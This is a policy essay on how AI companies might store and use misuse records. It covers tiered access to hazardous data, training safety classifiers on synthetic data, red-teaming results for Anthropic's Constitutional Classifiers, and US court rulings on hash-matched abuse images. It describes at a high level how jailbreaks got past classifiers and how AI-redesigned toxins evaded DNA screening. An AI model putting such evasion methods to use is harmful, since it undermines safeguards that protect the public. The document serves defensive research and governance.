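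The last part is a deletion date and a rule for moving jailbreaks and attack code down a level once a fix has made them less dangerous. A fixed deletion date matters more for biological detail, which rarely becomes safer.

Anthropic's 30-day store for its most capable models has several of these parts. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags it, and the log records the access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and audit logs that show access, so someone outside Anthropic can check. Anthropic's help page does not mention approval by a second person, and it gives no figures for the number of reviewers or how often they open conversations.

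### The protein designs at IBBIS

Biologists already keep one set of dangerous research data in a store with graded access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that researchers found AI tools could redesign proteins of concern, including the toxin ricin, so that DNA manufacturers' screening software missed them. The researchers kept this confidential, as people do with an unpatched software flaw. They worked with partners for ten months on testing methods and fixes, then published their findings in *Science* in October 2025, once companies had widely adopted the patches.

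Other scientists would need the underlying data to check or extend the work, but an attacker could use it too. The team therefore placed its sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Those approved sign an agreement suited to the material they will receive, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

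The arrangement also includes long-term plans. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and access permanently. An AI company's misuse store would need similar plans, because if the company went bankrupt, somebody would still have to guard or destroy its dangerous records.

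Because the team did not delete its designs in 2025, it could reuse them in a follow-up study instead of creating them again. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by ordering a redesigned sequence in pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences from the original project, including some unmodified ones, into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four screening tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 DNA letters, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before.

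The 2026 paper also keeps its conclusions separate from the hazardous information. It identifies the software providers only by number, so readers can see how much the tools differ but can't tell which company has the weakest one. The supplementary data is again available only through IBBIS.

But several members of the 2026 team had also worked on the 2025 paper, so their study is much better evidence for keeping the data than for the process of sharing it with strangers. Microsoft's account gives no figures for applications, refusals or waiting times, so it is hard to judge whether the committee is careful, slow or not very busy. The committee also has an easier task than the managers of a misuse log would, because the designs are a fixed collection with no customer secrets, and a month's delay is unlikely to lead to anyone's death.

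### Biosecurity data levels

The IBBIS tiers apply to one research project. Bloomfield and colleagues propose general levels for new data about pathogens, because AI models trained on such data might help people design more dangerous pathogens. Each level adds to the safeguards of the level below.

| Level | What it covers | Main control | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring | None required |
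| BDL-1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross between species, persist and escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use | A trusted research environment and decoys |
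| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | Facial recognition and a record of the data's origins |

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal later trained it further on sequences from human viruses, and its predictions improved. This supports guarding the data, but it also means that anyone who obtains the data can undo the developers' precaution.

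The boundaries between levels are less certain. The proposal assumes that experimental data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revising if this works well enough. They also criticise existing research rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They want an expert board to turn these definitions into objective rules. Until it does, two careful people could assign the same data to different levels.

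An AI company would have the same trouble with a phrase such as "meaningful help to an attacker". It could give reviewers more concrete questions, such as whether the AI's response corrected a mistake in the user's plan or contained a step that a specialist could not find in published work. Those questions take longer to answer than "Is this about a pathogen?", but two reviewers are more likely to agree.

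Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for governing certain biological data in the way institutions handle sensitive health records. It also stresses that nobody can recall dangerous data from the open web. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who signed the researchers' statement, accepts that restricting data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm public health. Yassif wants to control the large datasets that scientists have yet to create, but considers it an open question how much of that data to cover. The same reasoning would keep the most restricted level of a misuse store small, because an answer copied from a textbook is already public and wouldn't need to be kept there.

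### Slow and partial gatekeepers

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique from the University of Virginia, applies the data levels to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how it bound to human cells, work that might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

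Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on a pathogen during a significant outbreak. But in January nobody knew how large the outbreak would be, so an expert panel would have had to decide without that information. An exception that depends on a committee could therefore come too late to be useful.

A misuse store needs a faster exception to the approval rule for emergencies. If a user seems about to kill someone, a single reviewer should be able to open the full record immediately, provided that a second person examines the decision the next day. The company should also count these emergencies, because a team that declares them routinely is bypassing the approval rule.

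Gatekeepers can also be unfair. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees of the agency's own employees decide who may see certain human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these decisions can take months and are difficult or impossible to appeal, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals and of attempts to block disfavoured research. They recommend a guaranteed deadline, a neutral decision-maker and a right to appeal.

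An AI company has an even clearer conflict of interest, because its worst records are also evidence that its safeguards failed. It might readily show them to a friendly consultant but find reasons to refuse a critical auditor. IBBIS is a better model because its committee sits outside Microsoft, which funds the programme through an endowment. An endowment gives a donor less influence than a grant that must be renewed every year. An AI company could likewise let an outside panel hear appeals from auditors and researchers it has turned away.

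### Archives of removed war footage

Human-rights groups have faced a similar question about who should hold evidence. Social media companies remove graphic war videos, some of which show crimes. Coda Story reports that organisations such as Mnemonic and WITNESS have for years asked the companies to preserve such footage, and that the war in Syria showed how much evidence moderation algorithms were removing. According to Al Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, prosecutors would have had no case against Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander wanted by the International Criminal Court, without such videos.

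The companies have had little reason to run an archive themselves. The Conversation's *Facebook often removes evidence of atrocities in countries like Syria and Myanmar* argues that they have no obligation to preserve the footage and that people cannot trust them to do it. Al Majalla favours freestanding repositories called "evidence lockers". UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center examined them in its 2021 report *Digital Lockers*. The center has also joined Oxford researchers and the International Bar Association in a project on preserving banned footage for courts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*.

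Citizen journalists and technologists founded the Syrian Archive in 2014, and volunteers in groups like it could save a video while it was still public, without waiting for the companies. Nobody outside the AI company can save a private chatbot conversation this way unless the customer holds the logs. An independent archive of misuse records would therefore depend on the company to hand over the right ones, and the company would still need a well-run store of its own to find them.

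### An illustrative scheme with four tiers

*Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* (Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette, 2023) describes seven tiers of access to research data, because simply dividing data into public and restricted no longer protects the people the data describes. Four tiers are enough to show how an AI company might handle its misuse logs. The scheme below is invented, apart from the one-year period for CSAM, which comes from US law.

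| Tier | CSAM | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | Number and dates of reports | Categories, scores and decisions | Categories, scores and decisions |
| 2. Redacted cases | A written summary without sexual detail | The conversation with technical details blanked out | The conversation with code, passwords and victims' data blanked out |
| 3. Full text | Prompts and surrounding chat, without images | Exchanges that repeat published material | Exchanges with code for flaws that most users have patched |
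| 4. Most hazardous | The images | Answers that add to published material | Code for unpatched flaws, and stolen data |

Any jailbreak that still works goes in tier 4, whatever its subject. The access rules become stricter at each tier:

| Tier | Who may open it | Conditions | When the company deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety staff and auditors | The system logs each opening | After five years |
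| 2 | Trained reviewers, and auditors checking a sample | The reader gives a case number | After two years |
| 3 | Twenty named investigators | A second person approves, and the text is view-only | After one year |
| 4 | Four specialists | Someone outside the team approves, with a limit of five records a day | 90 days after the case closes |

CSAM needs its own rules within this scheme. The law limits access to it, so only the few employees who handle reports could open tiers 3 and 4. In both tiers, the one-year preservation period and the legal rules on destruction would replace the deletion dates in the table. Engineers and outside auditors would see only tiers 1 and 2.

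Records may need to be restricted for reasons other than severity. CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine development, plans to use tiered access for clinical data and trade secrets as well as for biological hazards. An AI company could likewise store names separately in every tier, since a specialist judging whether a protocol would work doesn't need to know who asked for it. An investigator looking for linked accounts may not need to see the protocol.

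The flagged conversation from Ghent would start in tier 4, because the model produced part of an answer and nobody has yet judged it. If a specialist finds that the answer only repeats a textbook, the exchange moves to tier 3, but the wording that got past the refusal stays in tier 4 until engineers fix the weakness. If the company bans the man and he appeals, a reviewer starts with the redacted version and can request the full text if they cannot decide without it.

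A cyber case would move more gradually. Many customers take weeks to install a software patch, so the AI company might keep the attack code in tier 4 for two months after the patch is released. It could blank out the victims' stolen passwords and card numbers immediately, since investigators rarely need them.

Because the company deletes tier 4 records quickly, an auditor who visits once a year, as Illinois will require, would find most of the worst records already gone. The company could let the auditor choose a random sample of biological and cyber cases each month, and then keep those records until the audit ends. The auditor should choose the sample because the company would be tempted to save the cases it handled well.

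## Whether misuse classifiers need the real material

Deleting the most hazardous records 90 days after a case closes would also affect engineers, who may want to train misuse classifiers on them much later. The loss matters little if synthetic data works as well as real logs for training.

The evidence for training misuse classifiers on synthetic data is fairly encouraging. Testing them on synthetic data is harder, because invented examples can't be used to measure how often a classifier makes mistakes with real users. Abuse images are a separate problem.

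### Training examples from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained classifiers mostly on text that language models had written. The team began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that sets out which kinds of content to allow and which to block. They turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A model with no training to refuse requests wrote questions in every category and answered them.
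2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software translated, reworded and disguised the examples, so that the classifiers would see the same request in many forms.
4. A model invented further attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks.

The team also added harmless text so that the classifiers would not flag such text too often. Outside contractors supplied it, and none came from Anthropic's customers. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

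The researchers tested chemical weapons classifiers on jailbreak attempts that included methods absent from the training data. The classifiers raised the share of attempts blocked from 14% to 95%. On 5,000 random real conversations, they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

An earlier prototype shows why the real conversations mattered. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the team had deliberately made it strict, and it refused about 44% of real traffic, too much for any company to use it. They later expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds, partly by using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The real text they needed for this tuning was ordinary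 conversation, which is much safer to keep than successful attacks.

Anthropic then found weaknesses in this design when human testers discovered attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless but were plainly dangerous when read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads both. To reduce the computing power this needed, they added a lightweight first check that uses the model's own internal calculations. This check covers all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a more compute-intensive classifier.

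| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with the cheap first check | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

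The final system takes about 40 times less compute to run than the single classifier that reads both. Its refusal rate comes from a month of checking real traffic without blocking anything. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

The final system's saving in cost over the two-classifier version is much clearer than its gain in security. If both had the same rate of weaknesses, testers making 198,000 attempts on the final system would have had nearly an even chance of finding at most one weakness. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

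Still, all these classifiers were trained mainly on synthetic data, and they stopped nearly everything that paid attackers tried. The redesign also suggests that a company may not need thousands of real attacks to learn from them, because once the team understood the new attacks, they fixed the problem mostly by changing the classifier's input.

Paid testers are a useful substitute for real attackers because they agree to let the company keep their prompts, but they have different aims. In the 2025 trial, many of the most successful testers exploited the scoring system, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected points. Someone planning an attack wants an answer that works and has no reason to exploit a scoring system.

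Synthetic data may also be unsafe to store. The model in the first step answers dangerous questions, so the training set contains hazardous content that the company has already labelled as harmful. A thief might find it as useful as a misuse log. However, it contains no customer secrets, and the company can delete it after training and generate more later.

### A nuclear classifier built without sharing secrets

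In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, built a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They worked under stricter limits, because the agency could not give the company classified information and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations.

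NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that was safe to share with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of prompts, some harmful and some harmless. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

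The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures imply that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in total. That is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 50 would still have about a 20% chance of flagging none of the 80.

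Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a test the classifier's designers wrote, but the prompts were deliberately alarming, and a real attacker might be more careful. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

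The method is promising for biology, where government scientists may also know things they can't tell a company. The experts turn their knowledge into a list of warning signs, so nobody has to hand over a weapon design or a customer's chat. But a list that is too specific could help an attacker, so someone with the right clearance has to decide how much detail to include.

### Classifiers that read a policy

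Some newer classifiers need no training examples for a new rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that read a developer's written policy along with the content they judge. If the developer changes the policy, the models apply the new version to the next message. A conventional classifier would need new labelled examples and more training.

This also lets companies share their rules without sharing anyone's conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies on protecting teenagers, which developers can give to the model as prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

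The models still need examples for testing. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had to apply several policies to the same text, and it matched the trusted labels on every policy in 46.3% of cases. GPT-5 Thinking, a larger general model, did so in 43.2% of cases, and OpenAI's internal safety model in 52.2%.

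The score looks worse than it is because one mistake makes the whole case count as wrong. If a model was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. A company can't calculate any of these rates without examples that people have labelled carefully. If the examples are all easy or all invented, the score may not reflect how accurate the model is with real users.

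*AdaGuard* (2026) presents another family of policy-reading classifiers. The same model was right about 89% of the time on one test and 72% on another, so measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test. Neither test measures how well the model would do on a particular company's traffic.

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that only reads the policy. It suggests the extra training may be worthwhile for complicated risks. The policy-reading models are also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version should examine. A company could start with a written policy on the day it discovers a new danger, then train a cheaper and more accurate classifier once it has enough examples. Those examples could be synthetic, although OpenAI's comparison does not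 show whether they would work as well as real ones.

### When a synthetic example is a crime

None of this transfers easily to images of child sexual abuse. A company can't have a model generate thousands of these images as training data, because they would also be illegal in many countries. US law also doesn't clearly let a company train on the real images it has to preserve.

A company could combine two kinds of lawful data. One classifier would learn to recognise sexual content from images of adults, another would learn to estimate age from ordinary photographs, and the system would flag an image when both gave a high score. This avoids the legal problem, but the system misses an image whenever either classifier does. If each catches 90% of what it should and their mistakes are independent, together they catch only 81%. They may also do worse on abuse images than on the pictures they learned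 from, and the company can't measure this without testing them on real abuse images.

Someone with legal authority to hold the images therefore has to be involved. In the safest arrangement, which works like a trusted research environment, the holder's own staff run the company's training program and release only the trained model and its test results. The main disadvantage is that the company's engineers can't look at the images the model got wrong, so they have to rely on someone else's description to work out why.

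Most AI companies don't have to train such a classifier themselves. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-safety technology, offers one that looks for new abuse images in training data, users' uploads and a model's outputs. OpenAI has used it to check uploads. Even if training requires real images, that doesn't mean every company needs its own collection.

### OpenAI's detection tool

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for new abuse images and offered it free to approved organisations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that a partnership with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and test the classifier on data from past cases, with controlled access. This strongly suggests that OpenAI did not consider lawful substitutes good enough on their own.

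Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abuse images. Each flag would be about twice as likely to be right, so reviewers would look at far fewer innocent family photographs. The new classifier also estimates whether an abuse image is AI-generated.

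Results from early users varied. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because companies may set different thresholds or have reasons not to ban someone. SafetyKit found that the tool caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

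OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and helped OpenAI distribute the tool. The model card explains why the share of correct flags can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic.

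Suppose, for example, that a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it correctly flags 900 images and wrongly flags one. But if a service receives 10 million uploads and only 100 are abuse images, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of abuse images is different, and a company can't learn that share from a test set.

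The model card also showed a serious weakness in detecting abuse of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed a share 2.5 to 4 times as large. Performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested the tool on video.

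Training on real images evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier works equally well for every child. One reason may be that collections from past cases contain few images of some groups, but the cause isn't yet known. OpenAI depends on other organisations for the data, so it can't simply gather more. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on Britain's national database of abuse images may perform quite differently. A shared test in a secure facility would allow a direct comparison, and ROOST notes that OpenAI calls for this kind of independent testing in its model card.

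### Permission to test

A company also needs to know whether its image generator can be made to produce child abuse images, but testing this directly creates contraband if the test succeeds. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, Runway, which makes video-generation models, promises thorough testing "to the extent legally permissible". That limit excludes the direct test, which is one of the most important.

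OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks US states for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies acting in good faith from liability. It would cover detecting and reporting abuse, preserving evidence, testing models, and developing technology to protect children, which might include training a classifier. OpenAI also asks for federal protection for testing image models, in cooperation with the Department of Justice. It accepts that neither protection should shield negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct.

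Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has also argued for a federal safe harbour. Arkansas law has an exception for testing, but it can't protect anyone from prosecution by the federal government or other states. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images, so a company with testers in several states would need compatible exceptions in those states' laws as well as in federal law.

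OpenAI's other proposals would make an exemption for testers more necessary. It wants states to make clear that someone who deliberately asks a model for abuse images has committed a crime even if the model refuses. A tester's prompts would look the same as that person's, and the tester's different purpose is hard to prove from the text alone.

Under a broad exemption for good-faith testing, someone caught generating abuse images could claim to be a researcher, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. The exemption could also lead companies to create large numbers of new images, some of which might resemble real children, and those images could leak. "Good faith" is a vague condition when the company that benefits from the test also decides how many images it needs.

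These objections are much weaker against a narrow exemption. The law could require testers to register before they start, work on isolated computers, log every prompt, and destroy each image once software has recorded the result. It could also require separate permissions for testing and training, since a test needs the image for a few seconds but a training set has to keep it. Britain's government proposed a similar scheme in November 2025, which would authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models.

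Refusing any exemption also causes harm. If companies can't look for these failures, users will find them first, and the images will reach people who want them.

### What real logs add

For text, the strongest remaining reason to keep real logs is that they contain tactics nobody at the company has thought of. Written rules can describe forbidden content quite well, but they can't list every way to disguise a request for it. Human testers find some of the methods the rules miss, and real attackers may find others because they have different skills, more time and their own goals.

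Cunningham and colleagues say their classifiers might improve with training data that looks more like real traffic, or with synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but they didn't compare the two. A developer might combine them by studying a few real attacks, writing hundreds of variations, and then deleting the originals.

Real traffic also gives realistic error rates, but much of the work of measuring them requires little or no hazardous content. A company can run a new classifier on live conversations without letting it block anything, and count the flags. Because nearly all users are harmless, a sudden jump in flags usually means more false alarms. A reviewer has to read a sample of the flagged conversations to confirm this, but the company can delete that sample after a few weeks.

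Missed attacks are harder to count. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The safeguards caught 96.1% of the forbidden images the model generated in its ordinary mode and 87.5% of those it generated in a mode that reasons before drawing, although about 99% of attempts had a safe result in both modes. The model produced far fewer forbidden images in the reasoning mode, and those that remained were apparently harder to detect. A detection rate therefore depends on which attacks reach the classifier, and OpenAI warns that its test prompts do not represent ordinary use.

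A company could help settle the dispute by comparing three classifiers of the same size, trained on the same number of examples. The first would be trained only on synthetic data, the second on synthetic data and paid testers' attacks, and the third on both of these plus confirmed misuse from January to June. The company would then test all three on real conversations from July to September, with thresholds set so that each flagged the same small share of harmless traffic.

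The test set should include attacks that the company's existing classifiers missed. Otherwise it would only measure how well the new classifiers agree with the old ones. A random sample of unflagged conversations would contain almost no attacks, so reviewers could instead search the unflagged conversations of accounts that the company later banned for another reason. They would still miss attackers whom nobody caught.

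If the classifier trained on real logs caught 91% of the attacks and the one trained on synthetic data caught 90%, the gain would hardly justify keeping a dangerous archive. If the first caught 97%, missed attacks would fall by more than two-thirds, and engineers would have a strong case for keeping the material. Anthropic could probably run this test with flagged conversations from consumer accounts, but not with the logs that business customers hold under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because it has agreed not to train on them.

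Repeating the test with older logs would show how quickly they lose their value. If adding conversations from a year ago to those from the past three months did not improve the classifiers, the company could delete the older ones without making the classifiers worse.

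## Whether police, courts and auditors can work without the content

Engineers may be able to delete a year-old conversation without making their classifiers worse, but a detective or an auditor might still need to read it. Having AI companies keep only hashes and labels, or leave the content with customers, works only if police, courts and auditors can act on what is left. The best evidence on this comes from the handling of abuse images. American companies have sent police automated matches for years, and judges disagree about what police may do with them.

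### Opening a matched file

In June 2015, Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that Google staff had previously classified as child sexual abuse. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's files. Google sent them to NCMEC with a label for the type of abuse, and NCMEC, which didn't open them either, forwarded them to a police task force in San Diego. An officer looked at them without a warrant and used detailed descriptions of them to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that opening the files was an unconstitutional search and vacated his conviction.

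The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they go no further. In a 1984 Supreme Court case, FedEx workers opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents, who did not need a warrant to look at it. In a 1980 case, someone received a package of films by mistake and read the explicit descriptions on the boxes, but the FBI needed a warrant to watch the films because nobody had watched them yet.

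The Ninth Circuit compared a hash match to reading the label on a box without looking inside. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had decided the opposite in 2018 and 2020, and the Eleventh Circuit sided with them in *United States v. Brillhart* in July 2026. It reasoned that a Google employee had already viewed the same file in another user's account, so the hash match only saved a second person from having to look.

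The Eleventh Circuit has the better argument about the mathematics, since an exact hash match leaves practically no doubt that two files are identical. But the Ninth Circuit had a good point about how little anyone knew of the images' content. As far as the evidence showed, Google had kept only the original image's hash and one of four generic labels, and nobody could name the employee who had viewed it, so nobody could tell the police what Wilson's pictures showed. Deleting the originals made Google's list much safer to hold, but it also meant the company could say very little about what a matching file showed.

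An inexact match gives police a weaker case for opening a file without a warrant. The tool at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) can flag slightly modified copies of a known video. The judges knew of no court that had let police open a file without a warrant because of an inexact match, and they declined to allow it. Perceptual hashes are inexact by design. A misuse classifier is even further from the FedEx case, because it can flag a picture or conversation that no human has ever seen. Even the Eleventh Circuit relied on an employee's earlier look at the file, and left open whether a search with no human involvement would count. Police in any jurisdiction would be wise to get a warrant before opening content that an AI company has flagged but nobody there has read.

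Police, courts and auditors can usually work without the content. In *United States v. Maher*, the court accepted that a hash match may well justify a warrant. In Johnson's case, the detective opened a few videos and then, on a prosecutor's advice, applied for a warrant without mentioning what was in them. The magistrate judge agreed that the detective had sufficient grounds but refused to sign because he thought no warrant was needed. The detective then opened the rest, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction because the detective had relied on the judge in good faith.

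The Fourth Circuit also admitted the evidence, because police had found it months later and largely by other means. The Second Circuit did the same on good-faith grounds, according to Independent Women's *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (2026), an opinion article. Wilson's case ended differently partly because prosecutors did not argue on appeal for any such exception.

His case also shows that a company should explain how its screening works when it reports a match. The officer's warrant application lacked that explanation and would have failed without his descriptions of the images. The Ninth Circuit agreed that more information about the screening might have been enough for a warrant. In the Fourth Circuit case, a government lawyer put the odds of a false match at one in 9.2 quintillion, but he or she had taken the figure from other cases and offered no evidence about Google's tool.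 Google said in an affidavit that the tool also finds "very similar" images. The Fourth Circuit held that prosecutors must prove in each case that the technology is reliable.

Even a perfect match can't correct a mistake by the person who classified the original. The same opinion cites a case in which Facebook reported matches to images that did not meet the federal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

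### When company staff look first

Nico Lowers uploaded 156 files to Google Drive, all of which matched Google's list. Google's reviewers opened 31 of them, and an NCMEC employee opened only the same 31. A detective in Virginia then opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant, and the Fourth Circuit held that this was unconstitutional. Under the court's reasoning, she could have opened any of the first 31 without a warrant.

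In much of the United States, a company's choice of which files its staff will view determines which ones police can open immediately. The San Diego task force therefore now gets a warrant before opening a file that the company has not viewed.

NCMEC can't easily view the files in the company's place. The Tenth Circuit held in 2016 that NCMEC is either part of the government or its agent, so the Fourth Amendment applies to its analysts too. The company's review also has to be its own choice. If police asked a company to open particular files, a judge could treat its staff as agents of the police, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to them as well.

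This conflicts with the sealed monitors that business customers want. If no employee can see a flagged conversation, the user has more privacy from the company, but police receive a report that no human has checked. Human review gives police faster access and catches false alarms before they reach an officer, but it exposes private conversations to strangers. OpenAI recommends human review before a company reports suspected child exploitation.

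In June, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain a user's location history from Google. Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States*, ask the court to decide whether users consent to a warrantless police search when they accept terms that let a company review and disclose their files. If the court rules that they do, it would matter much less whether an employee had looked at the files before police did.

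Another petition concerns a Snapchat video that software had matched to known abuse material. Wisconsin's highest court had allowed police to view it, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider the petition on September 28.

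### Reports that police can't use

In all the court cases, the reports came with the files and some account details. Many reports contain less. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 1.5 million AI-related reports that the organization received in 2025. The figures are rounded.

| Content of the reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information police could act on | 1,100,000 |
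| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompts included | 145,000 |
| Some connection to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
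| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |

Excluding Amazon's reports leaves about 330,000. In roughly 40% of those, NCMEC could not tell how AI was used. Another 44% lacked prompts, which are often the best evidence of what the user wanted.

Amazon's reports came from scanning material it had collected to train its AI models. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Amazon compared this data with hashes of known abuse images and removed the matches before training. Nearly all of it came from outside sources, but Amazon told NCMEC almost nothing about what those sources were, who had shared the material or whether it was still online. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable".

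Amazon replied that, because of how it sourced the data, it lacked the details that would make a report useful. In a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*), it said it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. It also told Bloomberg it had deliberately set the scan to catch too much, which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

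This defence is only partly convincing. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash. Not knowing where a picture came from would explain a missing web address, but not a missing file or hash, because Amazon's software needed both to find the match. NCMEC could at least have used the hash to try to identify the known image, and somebody could have checked the file to see whether the match was false. NCMEC said it learned about the false positives only a week before the story appeared.

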